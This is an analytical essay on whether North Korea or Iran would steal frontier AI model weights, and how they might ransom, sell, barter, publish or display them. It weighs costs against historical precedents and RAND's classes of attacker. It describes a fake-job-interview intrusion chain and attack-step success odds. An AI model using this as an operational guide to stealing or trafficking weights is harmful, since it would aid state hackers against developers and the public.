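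The insurer CNA reportedly paid $40 million in 2021 to recover its systems. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, refused to pay $20 million for stolen customer data and instead offered the same sum as a reward for catching the thieves.

Hackers could plausibly demand $100 million or more from a frontier developer, which has more money than most victims, but a payment that large is less likely. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with blackmailers, said that only 19% of its clients facing data theft alone paid in the third quarter of 2025. If a developer had the same 19% chance of paying $75 million, the demand would be worth about $14 million to the hackers on average, before the cost of laundering. The full $75 million would be a twentieth of what North Korea took from Bybit in one theft.

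The demand would also alert the developer to the theft. The developer could then look for the stolen copy, fix the weakness the hackers used and warn likely targets. For a state that wanted to use the model, $14 million might not make up for these setbacks.

### When the weights endanger other people

The case for paying is stronger if the model could help other people do serious harm. Publishing the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks would give that ability to any criminal with a few servers, and the victims would lose far more than the developer. If publication would cause $5 billion of damage worldwide, cutting the risk by 50 percentage points would be worth $2.5 billion to the public, compared with $100 million to the developer. A developer might pay more than its own losses justified because its staff felt responsible, or because it feared lawsuits and new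 laws. Its government might also approve or even encourage the payment, since OFAC can authorize payments despite its presumption against doing so.

The Shadow Brokers, a group whose members are not publicly known, set a precedent in August 2016 when they announced that they had hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and invited bids. They said they would release everything if they received a million bitcoin, then worth more than $500 million. Almost nobody paid. In April 2017 they published some of the tools anyway, including the code that the WannaCry ransomware used to spread a month later.

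The New York Times and The Intercept reported in February 2018 that US intelligence officers had paid a Russian intermediary $100,000 in 2017, after the April release, to buy back stolen NSA tools, but did not get them. The NSA had reportedly done more good by warning Microsoft about the flaw, which led to a fix before the code became public. A developer could respond to a threat similarly by using its own copy of the model to find flaws and helping software makers repair them. This would work less well because the NSA knew exactly which flaws its stolen tools used, while a developer can't list everything its model might find. Fixes also help only if people install them, and many of WannaCry's victims hadn't.

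Either state might prefer to bargain with Washington and ask for sanctions relief instead of bitcoin. The United States has made prisoner deals with Iran involving much larger sums than any corporate ransom. In January 2016 it flew $400 million in cash to Iran as Iran freed several Americans, although it described the money as the settlement of an old arms dispute. In 2023 it let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to Qatar as part of another prisoner exchange. Washington might consider a comparable concession justified if a stolen model threatened the world's computer networks.

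But unlike a government that frees a prisoner, one that returns stolen weights can keep a copy. Iran or North Korea could accept a concession, then make the same threat when it wanted something else. The extorting government would also have to admit the theft, which would expose it to retaliation, and persuade Washington that it was prepared to publish the weights. Publication would give the model to its enemies' hackers and prompt software makers to look for the flaws it had hoped to exploit. The more useful the model was to the state, the less believable the threat would be, unless its leaders had other reasons to want the weights made public.

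## Sale to other states

Unlike a ransom demand, a sale to another government need not alert the developer to the theft, and the seller could keep using its own copy. North Korea has sold missiles abroad since the 1980s, often in secret, and Iran was one of its main customers. But weights are harder to sell than missiles, and few governments would make good customers. No public report describes either state offering a model to anyone, so the case for a sale rests mostly on older deals in other goods.

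### Who might buy

A good customer would have the chips to run the model but no comparable model, and would be unable to steal one. It would also have to trust the seller enough to pay. A few servers can run one copy, so the need for chips rules out fewer countries than the other conditions do.

China has the chips, but its companies make the best free models and its state hackers are already spying on foreign AI research. Its models trail the best American ones at advanced hacking, so Beijing might pay for one of those if its own hackers had failed to steal it. But China handles most of North Korea's trade and has long tolerated its hackers, so it could ask for a copy as a favour instead of paying.

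Russia has no model near the frontier. It imports its best chips, but it could surely find a few servers to run one. It has also bought from North Korea and Iran before. However, it might not need a seller. Hackers from its foreign intelligence service got into US government departments in 2020 by tampering with an update to SolarWinds software, and Microsoft said in 2024 that the same hackers had accessed some of its source code.

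North Korea and Iran could also sell stolen weights to each other. Neither has a comparable model, and they have traded missiles for about four decades. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts suggest that its hackers are better than Iran's at breaking into well-guarded companies, so a sale from North Korea to Iran seems more likely than the reverse.

Smaller states under sanctions, such as Belarus, Myanmar and Cuba, probably couldn't steal a frontier model. They would also struggle to pay for one, and free models would be good enough for most things they might want to do, such as watching dissidents. The Gulf monarchies have money and large numbers of American chips, but they can buy access to American models legally, and they would risk losing their chip licences if the US government caught them with a stolen model.

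An established company that bought stolen weights would risk being sued. Ransomware gangs have less to fear from the courts, and some could afford the weights. Brokers who buy software flaws and resell them to governments might also buy weights. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for a set of flaws that would give full control of a phone.

A thief with few possible buyers may have to accept a low price, though. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing hacking tools from the company and selling them to a Russian broker. US prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million, while Williams received about $1.3 million.

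### What a buyer might pay

Banerjee's quick guess, made without any calculation, is that other countries might pay more than $100 million for a stolen frontier model, but he doubts that it is worth much. He argues that the model would have only a short lead over free ones and that its weights reveal little about how to build the next one. He also argues that a thief couldn't make money by offering the model to the public, because the developer has more chips and could charge less.

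His price also fits awkwardly with his assumption that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy. Apart from the United States, the main country in that race is China, which already has good models and good hackers.

How much a buyer should pay depends on its alternatives. Suppose a stolen model would be worth $150 million to a state before free models caught up, and the state thinks there is an 80% chance that the seller's copy is genuine. If the state has no other way to get the model, it could pay up to the copy's expected value of $120 million.

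Now suppose the state's own hackers could attempt the theft for $20 million with a 50% chance of success. That attempt is worth $55 million on average (50% × $150 million − $20 million), so the state should pay the seller at most $65 million. All these numbers are invented, but they show why a customer with skilled hackers would pay less.

### The trouble with selling information

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a paradox in selling information. Buyers can't know what the information is worth until they have it, and once they have it they have no reason to pay. A buyer who tested stolen weights on its own machines before paying would already have a copy of them.

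This problem is smaller for model weights than it sounds. Leppälä (2013) replied in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information* that a buyer can often judge beforehand whether information is relevant to its needs, but can't be sure that the seller has the information and will hand it over. Developers and government institutes publish test results for frontier models, so the models' abilities are fairly well known and a buyer would mostly worry about fraud.

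To demonstrate that it has the weights, the seller could run the model on its own server and let the buyer send it problems. A swindler could fake this by passing the problems to an ordinary commercial account, but the buyer could ask for advanced hacking work that the public version refuses. If the model did the work, that would show the seller had access to an unrestricted model, though perhaps only through a hijacked account at one of the developer's trusted customers. The seller could also send part of the weights file as a sample, but a buyer without the original would have nothing to compare it with.

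The seller could hand over the weights in instalments as payments arrived. But most of a model is useless without the rest, so a buyer who had paid for nine-tenths of it would still depend on the seller for the last tenth.

Once the buyer has the whole file, it can sell copies too. Arrow noted that any one purchaser can break the original owner's monopoly, because reproducing information costs almost nothing. The seller also can't credibly promise exclusivity, because it can't prove that it has deleted every copy it holds.

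Suppose a model gives its user a six-month lead over free models, and that lead is worth $60 million at the start and $10 million less each month. The seller finds a new customer every two months, and each earlier customer could also sell the file. In the table, each additional possible seller is assumed to halve the price.

| Months after the theft | Worth to the new customer | Possible sellers | Price |
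|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 million | 1 | $60 million |
| 2 | $40 million | 2 | $20 million |
| 4 | $20 million | 3 | $5 million |

The seller earns $85 million at most, compared with $120 million if no customer ever resold. It would probably earn less, because the first customer would expect the later sales and refuse to pay the full $60 million. Several states using the same model to find software flaws would also interfere with one another, because if a victim caught one of them using a flaw and the software's maker fixed it, they would all lose it.

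The seller could avoid much of this by selling access instead of a copy. It would run the model itself and charge for each job, so customers could test the model but not resell it. That would require more servers than North Korea or Iran is known to have, and a foreign intelligence service buying access would have to reveal its targets to the seller.

### Payment in chips, fuel or weapons

Sanctions make it difficult for either state to receive $100 million through a bank, so both might prefer payment in goods. Chips would be especially useful, because the seller could use them to run more copies of the stolen model. But Russia has few chips to spare, and China needs the model less than Russia does.

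Fuel would be easier to arrange. At an assumed $100 a barrel, $100 million would buy a million barrels of refined fuel, twice what UN sanctions allow North Korea to import in a year. Iran exports oil, so it would probably want weapons instead, such as air defences to replace those Israel has destroyed.

A buyer could also pay by running the model in its own data centre and letting the seller's hackers use it. This would suit a seller with few chips, though it would carry the same risks as renting servers abroad.

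Russia already pays North Korea partly in goods. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which eleven countries set up to replace the UN panel that Russia had vetoed, found that North Korea had sent Russia about 9 million rounds of artillery ammunition and more than 100 ballistic missiles, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea supplied Russia with 9 mn rounds of ammunition*. In return, Russia supplied at least one Pantsir mobile air defence system. Daily Excelsior's *US, allies accuse North Korea and Russia of flagrantly violating UN sanctions* also lists refined fuel and military training. Homeland Security News Wire's *North Korea Grows Stronger as South Korea Reckons with Fading U.S. Support* (2026) mentions food, technical help and the deferral of North Korea's debts.

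These dealings would make it easier to barter a model. Russia and North Korea already have ships, trains and officials that could handle the exchange, and The Moscow Times reports that North Korea already sends AI students and researchers to Russia. Russia would also have a reason to keep its side of the deal after receiving the weights, because cheating North Korea could put its supply of artillery powder at risk. An analyst quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *A bridge, missiles, and billions in revenue* says North Korea makes powder that Russian factories can't produce in sufficient quantity.

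The same trade also reduces North Korea's need to sell a model. Realitatea's *Cu cât s-a îmbogățit Kim Jong Un de pe urma războiului* reports a Bloomberg Economics estimate that North Korea received about $22 billion from its military cooperation with Russia between 2022 and 2025, some of it in goods or technology. A sale at Banerjee's $100 million would add less than 2% to the yearly average of about $5.5 billion. A model might be more useful to North Korea for keeping Russia interested once the war ends and Russia needs fewer shells. *The Russia-North Korea Partnership* (Abramson, 2026) describes the relationship as one of self-interest, which suggests that Russian help will shrink if North Korea has less to offer.

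Iran supplied Russia with finished Shahed drones in 2022, then helped it build a factory for them in a deal worth about $1.75 billion, according to leaked documents. By 2025 Russia was making most of these drones itself and needed Iran much less. A buyer of model weights would need the seller much less as soon as it received the file, so the seller would have to get whatever it wanted beforehand.

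### Missiles and the Syrian reactor

North Korea's missile exports are the best evidence that it would sell dangerous technology to other states for money. In 1998 its state news agency said that it exported missiles to earn foreign currency. Two years later its negotiators asked the United States for $1 billion a year to stop.

North Korea has also sold missile factories. Arms Control Wonk (2010) cites a 1992 press report that North Korea had shipped Syria a complete factory for making Scuds, Soviet-designed short-range missiles, for about $300 million in 2010 prices. Around the same time, it was supplying factories for the longer-range Nodong to Syria, Iran and Pakistan.

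A seller has to build every missile it delivers, and a country that fires its missiles has to order more. North Korea could therefore sell the same design for years, and its customers couldn't easily compete with it. Model weights can simply be copied, so a customer needs only one delivery and can then supply everyone else. A missile factory is a closer comparison, since the buyer can use it to make its own missiles, but the factory still needs steel, fuel and trained workers. Missiles are also easier to sell because a customer can watch a test launch without gaining the ability to build the missile.

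Weights would be much easier to deliver than missiles because they could be sent as a file, without a ship. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship carrying 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen under sacks of cement. The United States let the cargo go because Yemen had bought it legally.

The nuclear reactor that North Korea helped Syria build is a more extreme case. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials said that construction began around 2001 and that nuclear cooperation between the two countries probably dated from 1997. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before it started running. When a reporter asked about North Korea's motive, the officials answered "Cash." They had considered whether North Korea wanted the plutonium for itself and concluded that the reactor was for Syria. They declined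 to say how much Syria had paid.

The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters. At the time of the Israeli strike, they had only medium confidence that North Koreans had helped build the reactor, but their confidence rose afterwards. Syria denied that the building was a reactor. If the officials were right, North Korea was willing to sell something far more provocative than a language model, and kept doing so after its first nuclear test in 2006 brought UN sanctions.

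A reactor takes years to build, and senior North Korean nuclear staff visited Syria repeatedly while it was building one. Syria depended on them throughout, so North Korea could have stopped work if Syria stopped paying. The work also left traces, including photographs from inside the building. A sale of weights might involve only a large file transfer or a disk in a diplomat's bag, and might go undetected until the buyer used the model.

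### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and built its network of suppliers. He then used that network to sell enrichment technology abroad, mainly to Iran, Libya and North Korea. According to openDemocracy, Iranian officials paid about $3 million in 1987 for designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. They struggled to build working machines from the designs, so from 1993 they bought complete centrifuges and parts. This equipment became the basis of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

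Stolen weights resemble Khan's finished centrifuges more than his drawings, because the buyer has nothing left to build. Khan's customers also needed thousands of parts, and Dawn reports that many came from workshops in Europe and South-East Asia. The network could keep selling these parts, but investigators could also intercept them.

Khan sold much the same technology to several countries, and none of them seems to have become a rival seller. A state that buys secret technology may prefer to keep it scarce, and reselling it would increase the risk of exposure. Weights might therefore hold their price better than in the table above, although they are far easier to copy than a centrifuge.

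Carnegie Endowment (2005) traces some of Khan's stock to parts left over when Pakistan moved to a better centrifuge. A state that stole a newer model might similarly sell its old one. But old weights would not stay useful for decades, as the older centrifuges did.

The network also provides a precedent for barter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pakistan Network* cites the view of Robert Nelson, a fellow at the Council, that Pakistan traded nuclear technology to North Korea for missile technology. Pakistani leaders have said that they paid cash for the missiles. If Nelson is right, each country could still use the technology it traded, as a seller of model weights could.

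In late 2003 Libya, one of Khan's customers, agreed to give up its nuclear programme and handed over documents and equipment that helped expose his sales. A state that sold stolen weights would likewise have to trust the buyer never to reveal the sale in exchange for better relations with Washington.

### The Mabna Institute

The closest Iranian precedent is the Mabna Institute, a Tehran company accused of hacking universities for the Revolutionary Guards. *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, 2026) alleges that Mabna's hackers got into about 8,000 professors' accounts and stole at least 31.5 terabytes of academic material. Two Iranian websites, Megapaper and Gigapaper, sold copies of the stolen work and access to foreign university libraries through professors' accounts, respectively.

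The 2018 *Sealed Indictment* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York also alleges that the businessman behind Megapaper had contracts with several Iranian public universities and directed some of the hacking himself. American universities had spent about $3.4 billion to obtain the material. Defense One (2026) notes that prosecutors did not call this sum a loss, and the figure does not show what Iranian customers paid. None of the allegations has gone to trial.

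Journal articles are easier to sell than weights. Anyone with a laptop can read them, and there are so many millions of them that selling one hardly affects the price of the next. The customers in this case were in Iran, so they could pay in local currency and had someone to complain to if a password didn't work. The case is evidence that Iranian hackers sell stolen research at home, but much weaker evidence that they would sell it to a foreign government.

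According to the indictment, the Guards also paid for part of the university campaign. A buyer that commissions a theft chooses what it wants and can supervise the work, so it avoids some of the difficulty of judging a stranger's offer. An Iranian contractor might therefore steal a model for the Guards and look for a foreign customer only if the Guards lost interest. The 2026 charges also accuse Mesri and several other Mabna hackers of taking part in the attack on HBO, so the company's hackers allegedly tried both to sell stolen material and to hold it to ransom.

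## Prestige, retaliation and public release

A state could also steal a model for reasons other than money. It might want to look technically advanced or to harm or humiliate an enemy, and its officials might want to impress their own leaders. North Korea and Iran have both shown off their own AI, but free models seem good enough for that. US officials have also accused both countries of leaking stolen files to punish people who offended them. Those leaks hurt because people could read the files, which they can't do with model weights.

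### North Korea's Fountain of Wisdom

In October 2026 North Korea showed its first known chatbot, "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom", at an IT exhibition in Pyongyang. A banner beside it announced a generative AI model of "our style", the usual North Korean phrase for something home-made. According to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), Kim Il Sung University's AI institute built the chatbot with a Pyongyang software company, and it answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English. State television showed it on 17 November. ynet describes a screen much like ChatGPT's, with past questions about game-design software and a headache remedy.

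38 North studied the footage and thought the model was more likely an open-weight one from an American or Chinese laboratory, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. North Korea lacks the big data centres needed to train a large model from scratch. The screen displays a warning to avoid "socio-political content or uncultured questions". According to New Atlas, 38 North took this as a hint that the model can answer more than science questions. The system also seems to use a separate program, called a classifier, to sort each question before it reaches the model. Engineers would have less need for such precautions if they had trained the model only on approved texts.

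Nobody outside North Korea knows the model's size or what hardware it runs on. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* says the institute may have trained its own model, further trained a free one, connected one to a library of approved documents, or only written instructions for one. The article also suggests that Chinese companies may have helped, but its only reason is that the two governments are close. Nothing public suggests that the model was stolen.

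In 2025, well before the exhibition, the institute's director said it wanted to develop generative AI based on the Korean language, according to RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию*. The article adds that NK News doubted North Korea could build an equivalent of ChatGPT. The Korea Times (2025) reported that one of the institute's researchers described its approach as acquiring advanced technology and adapting it for domestic use. Adapting a free model would fit that description.

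A stolen frontier model would hardly have improved the display. *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) points out that most North Koreans can use only a closed national network. They therefore have nothing to compare the chatbot with. A more capable model would probably also contain more information about the Kim family that the institute would have to suppress.

### Iran's national AI platform

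Iran unveiled a prototype of its national AI platform, a shared system for running AI models, in March 2025. Officials claimed it would keep working under sanctions or if the country lost its internet connection, according to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype*. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, said it used domestic algorithms and did not rely on foreign APIs, which let a program send requests to another company's model. CISTC's *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway*, an official Iranian account, presents this as technological independence. Another official spoke of eventually reaching human-like general intelligence, according to CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements*.

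These claims could all be true of a platform that runs foreign models, because Iranian software could run a downloaded American or Chinese model on Iranian servers without a foreign API. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران* (2026) reports that the platform had more than 20 language models for Persian and specialist data by September 2025, about a year after the first trial version. That pace suggests, but doesn't prove, that the engineers adapted existing free models. According to CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, Afshin also planned a large Persian model to reduce Iran's dependence on foreign ones, so Iran presumably still depended on them.

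Al-Araby Al-Jadeed also mentions an expected capacity of 400 petaflops by 2026. If that refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, it equals about 400 H100 chips, or 50 of the eight-chip servers in the earlier example. It is unclear whether Iran reached that capacity. In 2026, during the war with Israel and the United States, a strike hit the data centre at Sharif University of Technology that supported the platform. Officials said the core software had survived and promised to rebuild with help from private companies, according to Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped*.

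### How a developer could recognise its model

A stolen model is awkward to show off because its developer may recognise it if outsiders are allowed to use it. Without that access, outsiders have only the government's word that the model is any good.

A developer can most easily recognize a copy of its model if it can obtain the suspect weights, because it can then compare the two files number by number. Moderate retraining changes most of the numbers only slightly, so an altered copy is still far more similar to the original than a separately trained model is.

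If the developer can only ask the suspected copy questions, it has to look for answers that an unrelated model would be unlikely to give. It might have trained its model to answer a meaningless phrase with a particular word, or it might know of an odd mistake the model makes. It can also count how often the two models' answers match. Suppose it asks both models 50 obscure questions, each with ten equally plausible answers. An unrelated model would match the original about five times (50 × 10%), while a retrained copy might match it 40 times.

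In 2024, Chinese researchers used evidence of this kind to argue that a model Stanford students had released as their own was copied from the researchers' free model. The two models made the same mistakes, and the students' model could read ancient characters from bamboo strips that a Tsinghua University team had scanned and labelled but not published. Two of the students apologised.

Matching answers alone don't prove that someone stole the weights, since a model distilled from the original would also give many of the same answers. A developer would need other evidence, such as traces of a break-in, to rule out distillation.

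A television broadcast would give the developer much less evidence that its model had been stolen. North Korea could run a stolen model behind the Fountain of Wisdom screen, broadcast a few harmless answers and probably never hear from the developer. But foreign experts would assume it was a free model, as 38 North did, so the theft would not add to North Korea's prestige abroad.

### What exposure would cost

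The risk of exposure would probably not stop either government from stealing a model. Both routinely deny hacking, as Kim Jong Un's sister Kim Yo Jong did after the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and stolen money is just as useful if nobody believes the denial. Exposure would matter more if the motive were prestige, because a convincing match with an American model would discredit a claim to have built it, even if the government denied the theft.

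A government might instead boast about the theft, much as Iran displayed the American drone it captured. But that drone had come down on Iranian territory, and Iran could claim some engineering skill for building a copy. Stealing model weights would show only that the government's hackers are good, and admitting to the theft would make it easier for the United States to justify a response.

North Korea might also prefer to be seen building its own model rather than stealing one. In early 2025 a pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan said China had matched ChatGPT cheaply and without advanced chips, referring to DeepSeek. The headline of The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US* attributes that view to North Korea. The appeal was that China had apparently succeeded despite American restrictions. Stealing a model from an American company would suggest that North Korea couldn't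 do the same.

### Favour inside the regime

An official can try to impress a leader in private, so the risk of someone recognizing the stolen model matters much less. Both governments have given officials reasons to try. Kim Jong Un linked AI and unmanned weapons to "great-power status" at an arms exhibition in 2025, according to The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*. The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI* reports that the newspaper of North Korea's ruling party has called for new university departments in AI.

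In August 2024, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei told Iran's new government that its predecessor's AI initiative "unfortunately remains unfinished", according to the security company Recorded Future. First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref has since said Iran could join the world's top ten in AI before the government's term ends, the Russian site Vestnik Kavkaza reports. Tehran Times' *AI expo opens to showcase domestic capabilities, promote technology use in governance* describes a November 2026 exhibition aimed mainly at policymakers and officials. The exhibition included seven AI assistants from the vice-presidency for science, one of them for the president, but most of the government assistants were still being tested.

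An institute under this pressure might want a better model to power the president's assistant. A hacking unit could present a stolen model as an achievement even if it was of little use to the state. The commander might be promoted, while the government would bear the risk. Competition between the Revolutionary Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence would strengthen this motive.

This is conjecture, and there are easier ways to please a leader. North Korean hackers can bring home cryptocurrency, whose value is easy to measure. Iranian science officials like to cite international rankings of published research, which a secret model would not improve. NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* argues that Pyongyang sees AI mainly as a tool for national development. If so, its leaders may care more about a useful factory program than about owning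 the best American model.

### The attack on Sony Pictures

North Korea's best-known retaliatory hack was against Sony Pictures. In June 2014 its foreign ministry condemned the studio's film *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un, as an act of war. On 24 November Sony's employees found a skull and a message from the "Guardians of Peace" on their screens. The hackers wiped thousands of computers and published unreleased films, employees' personal details and executives' emails.

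The hackers had emailed Sony executives a demand for money three days earlier, but their later threats concerned the film. On 16 December they threatened cinemas, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001. The large American chains dropped the film and Sony cancelled its release. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December. North Korea denied involvement but said the attack might be a "righteous deed" by its supporters, so it could welcome the attack without accepting responsibility.

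The Sony hack had mixed results for North Korea. Sony still released the film in a few hundred cinemas and online, where it earned about $40 million within a month. But Sony's co-chair, Amy Pascal, left her post after leaked emails showed her joking about President Obama's taste in films, and another studio dropped a thriller set in North Korea. In January 2015 the United States sanctioned the Reconnaissance General Bureau, two companies and ten people, a modest penalty for a country already under heavy sanctions.

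The Sony case shows that North Korea will attack a company for reasons other than profit, but it is weaker evidence that North Korea would publish model weights. The attack hurt Sony because its computers stopped working and journalists could read its emails. Hackers who could steal an AI developer's weights could probably also steal its executives' emails, which would be much smaller and attract more press coverage.

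### Iranian hack-and-leak operations

In a hack-and-leak operation, hackers steal private files and publish them to damage the owner. Several cases attributed to Iran followed a specific grievance. In October 2013 Sheldon Adelson, the head of the casino company Las Vegas Sands, suggested that the United States explode a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert as a warning. Four months later hackers wiped many of the company's computers and posted employees' personal details on its websites. The US intelligence chief later blamed Iran.

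In January 2023, hackers offered the customer records of the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* for sale after it invited cartoons mocking Khamenei. Microsoft attributed the operation to an Iranian company. Albania, which hosts an exiled Iranian opposition group, suffered a destructive cyberattack and a series of leaks in 2022 and broke off diplomatic relations with Iran.

A leak can also fail to attract attention. In 2024, according to US prosecutors, hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guards stole documents from Donald Trump's presidential campaign and offered them to journalists. Several major newspapers declined to publish them. A leak of model weights would depend less on the press, because people who want the weights would not need a newspaper to tell them what the file contained.

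American AI companies could plausibly become targets for Iranian retaliation. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Iran also has a grievance over the strike on its own AI platform. The president of Sharif University said Iran's armed forces would respond "in the field", though that sounds more like a threat of military attack than of a leak. An Iranian commander might see publishing an American model as a fitting response, but no Iranian official is known to have proposed it.

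### Who would gain from publication

Publishing a model's weights takes no AI chips, unlike using the model, so a chip shortage would not prevent either state from doing it. A hacker only has to put the file on a file-sharing network, where users copy it from one another and no single company can remove it.

But publishing the weights would give the model to everyone, including the software makers whose flaws the thief hoped to exploit. The governments of the United States, South Korea and Israel can probably get the best American models anyway, so those countries would gain less than countries whose citizens can't buy access legally. Criminal gangs could use the model to compete with North Korea's hackers for the same cryptocurrency.

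Publicly releasing a model that was good at hacking would expose Iran more than North Korea, which has far fewer computers connected to the internet. In June 2025 Predatory Sparrow, a group widely linked to Israel, disrupted Iran's Bank Sepah, destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency from the Iranian exchange Nobitex and published the exchange's source code. A free copy of a powerful hacking model would help groups like this, including Iranian dissidents without government backing.

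North Korea may also be less worried about harming friendly countries. WannaCry infected computers at Russia's interior ministry and Chinese universities, though perhaps unintentionally.

Either state could instead give the model to its allies privately. Aref has said that Iran makes its technological achievements available to friendly states, according to Mehr News. He was talking about Iran's own technology, but privately giving stolen weights to Russia would also win some gratitude, without making the model available to Israeli hackers.

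A state could also use the model first and publish it later. Suppose the model's usefulness falls steadily to zero over six months. The state would get three-quarters of the total benefit in the first three months, when the model is most useful. Under the assumptions in the ransom example, publishing the model at that point would still cost the developer about $100 million. The state would lose the remaining quarter of the benefit, could no longer use the threat of publication in bargaining, and would alert the developer to the theft.

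The state would have the least to lose from publishing the weights if it was about to lose the use of the model anyway. Iran could be in that position during a war if it expected bombing to destroy its servers, and by then it might care little about new sanctions.

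## Whether theft would be worth the investment

A government that wants a frontier model for any of these purposes still has to decide whether to send its hackers after one. Stealing the weights makes sense if:

chance of success × added value > cost of the operation + income its staff would otherwise earn + expected retaliation

Expected retaliation is the chance that the victim's government blames the thief, multiplied by the harm that government's response would do. The thief pays for the operation whether or not it works, so if success is unlikely, the weights must be very valuable to justify the attempt. No public evidence suggests that either government makes this calculation formally, but it shows which assumptions matter most.

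### What an operation costs

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacks on AI developers into five classes of operational capacity, by the staff, time and money behind them.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
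| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs (and company insiders) |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

These definitions don't name any state. RAND includes North Korea among its examples of government spending on hacking, citing an alleged $400 million to $800 million from a 2015 news report about a defector. It does not use that figure to put North Korea in a class.

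The fourth class seems the best fit for both countries' intelligence services. Iranian contractors working for themselves would fit the third. North Korea could probably find the $1 billion for an operation of the fifth class, but it is much less likely to have the 1,000 experts.

A $10 million budget for 100 people is $100,000 each, and both governments surely pay their hackers far less than that. RAND also notes that a state already has tools and servers from earlier operations, which makes another attack much cheaper than starting from nothing. A fourth-class operation might therefore cost either government well under $10 million.

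### How likely it would have to be to work

An operation that costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of success is worthwhile only if the stolen model would be worth more than $200 million ($10 million ÷ 0.05), before counting any other costs. That is twice the central estimate of $100 million for what a stolen model would add to North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts. If the model were worth $100 million, the chance of success would have to be above 10%.

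A third-class operation costing $1 million would need a 1% chance of success to break even on the same prize, though a team of ten is less likely to succeed than a team of 100. An operation costing $1 billion would lose money even if it were certain to succeed.

The 5% is only a guess. The nearest thing to evidence is RAND's set of scores, compiled from interviews with experts who judged how likely each class of attacker was to complete a single step of an attack against an average technology company. They gave an attacker in the fourth class a 40 to 60% chance of getting its own candidate hired, a 60 to 80% chance of bribing an employee, and more than an 80% chance of tricking staff into giving up access.

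A theft usually needs several such steps in a row. If each of four steps had a 50% chance of success, all four would succeed about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). A frontier developer is probably better defended than the average company, which would lower the figure, but hackers who fail at one step can often try again or find another way in. The real chance could easily be 1% or 20%.

### What North Korea's hackers earn instead

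North Korea's hackers have a very profitable alternative in cryptocurrency theft. The FBI blames the country for taking more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on or around 29 October 2026. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft (NDTV Profit, 2026).

Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes a hacking campaign that lasted about five months. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names.

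In September, a fake project director approached another Binance engineer through a real jobs site. After two interviews, the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto a company computer, and malware hidden in it gave the hackers control. On 20 October they used that computer to take over two more engineers' machines. Nine days later they ran their own code on Binance's systems and emptied a wallet.

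The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. That leaves nearly $3.5 billion before laundering costs. The table gives yearly totals from Finance.ua (2026), which took the 2026 figure from the analysis firm TRM Labs and the others from Chainalysis.

| Year | Cryptocurrency stolen by North Korean hackers |
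|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.65 billion |
| 2023 | $660 million |
| 2024 | $1.3 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion |
| 2026 | $7.4 billion |

North Korean hackers' thefts over the last two years add up to $9.4 billion. Finance.ua compares the 2026 total with a UN estimate of $16.45 billion for North Korea's entire economic output in 2023. Without the Binance money that was later frozen, the 2026 total would be about $1.1 billion, less than the year before. A few huge thefts make up most of this income, so the hackers can't count on it every year.

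According to The Block, Binance also says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026. If those were all separate attempts and the October theft was the only success, one attempt in 58 worked, and the average attempt brought in about $60 million ($3.5 billion ÷ 58). By comparison, an attempt to steal weights worth $100 million, with a 5% chance of success, is worth $5 million on average.

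This comparison makes cryptocurrency theft look better than it should, because it uses the largest such theft ever and many of the 57 attempts probably took much less effort than a year's work by 100 people. But if the one successful attempt had brought in only as much as the $1.5 billion Bybit theft, the average per attempt would still be about $26 million.

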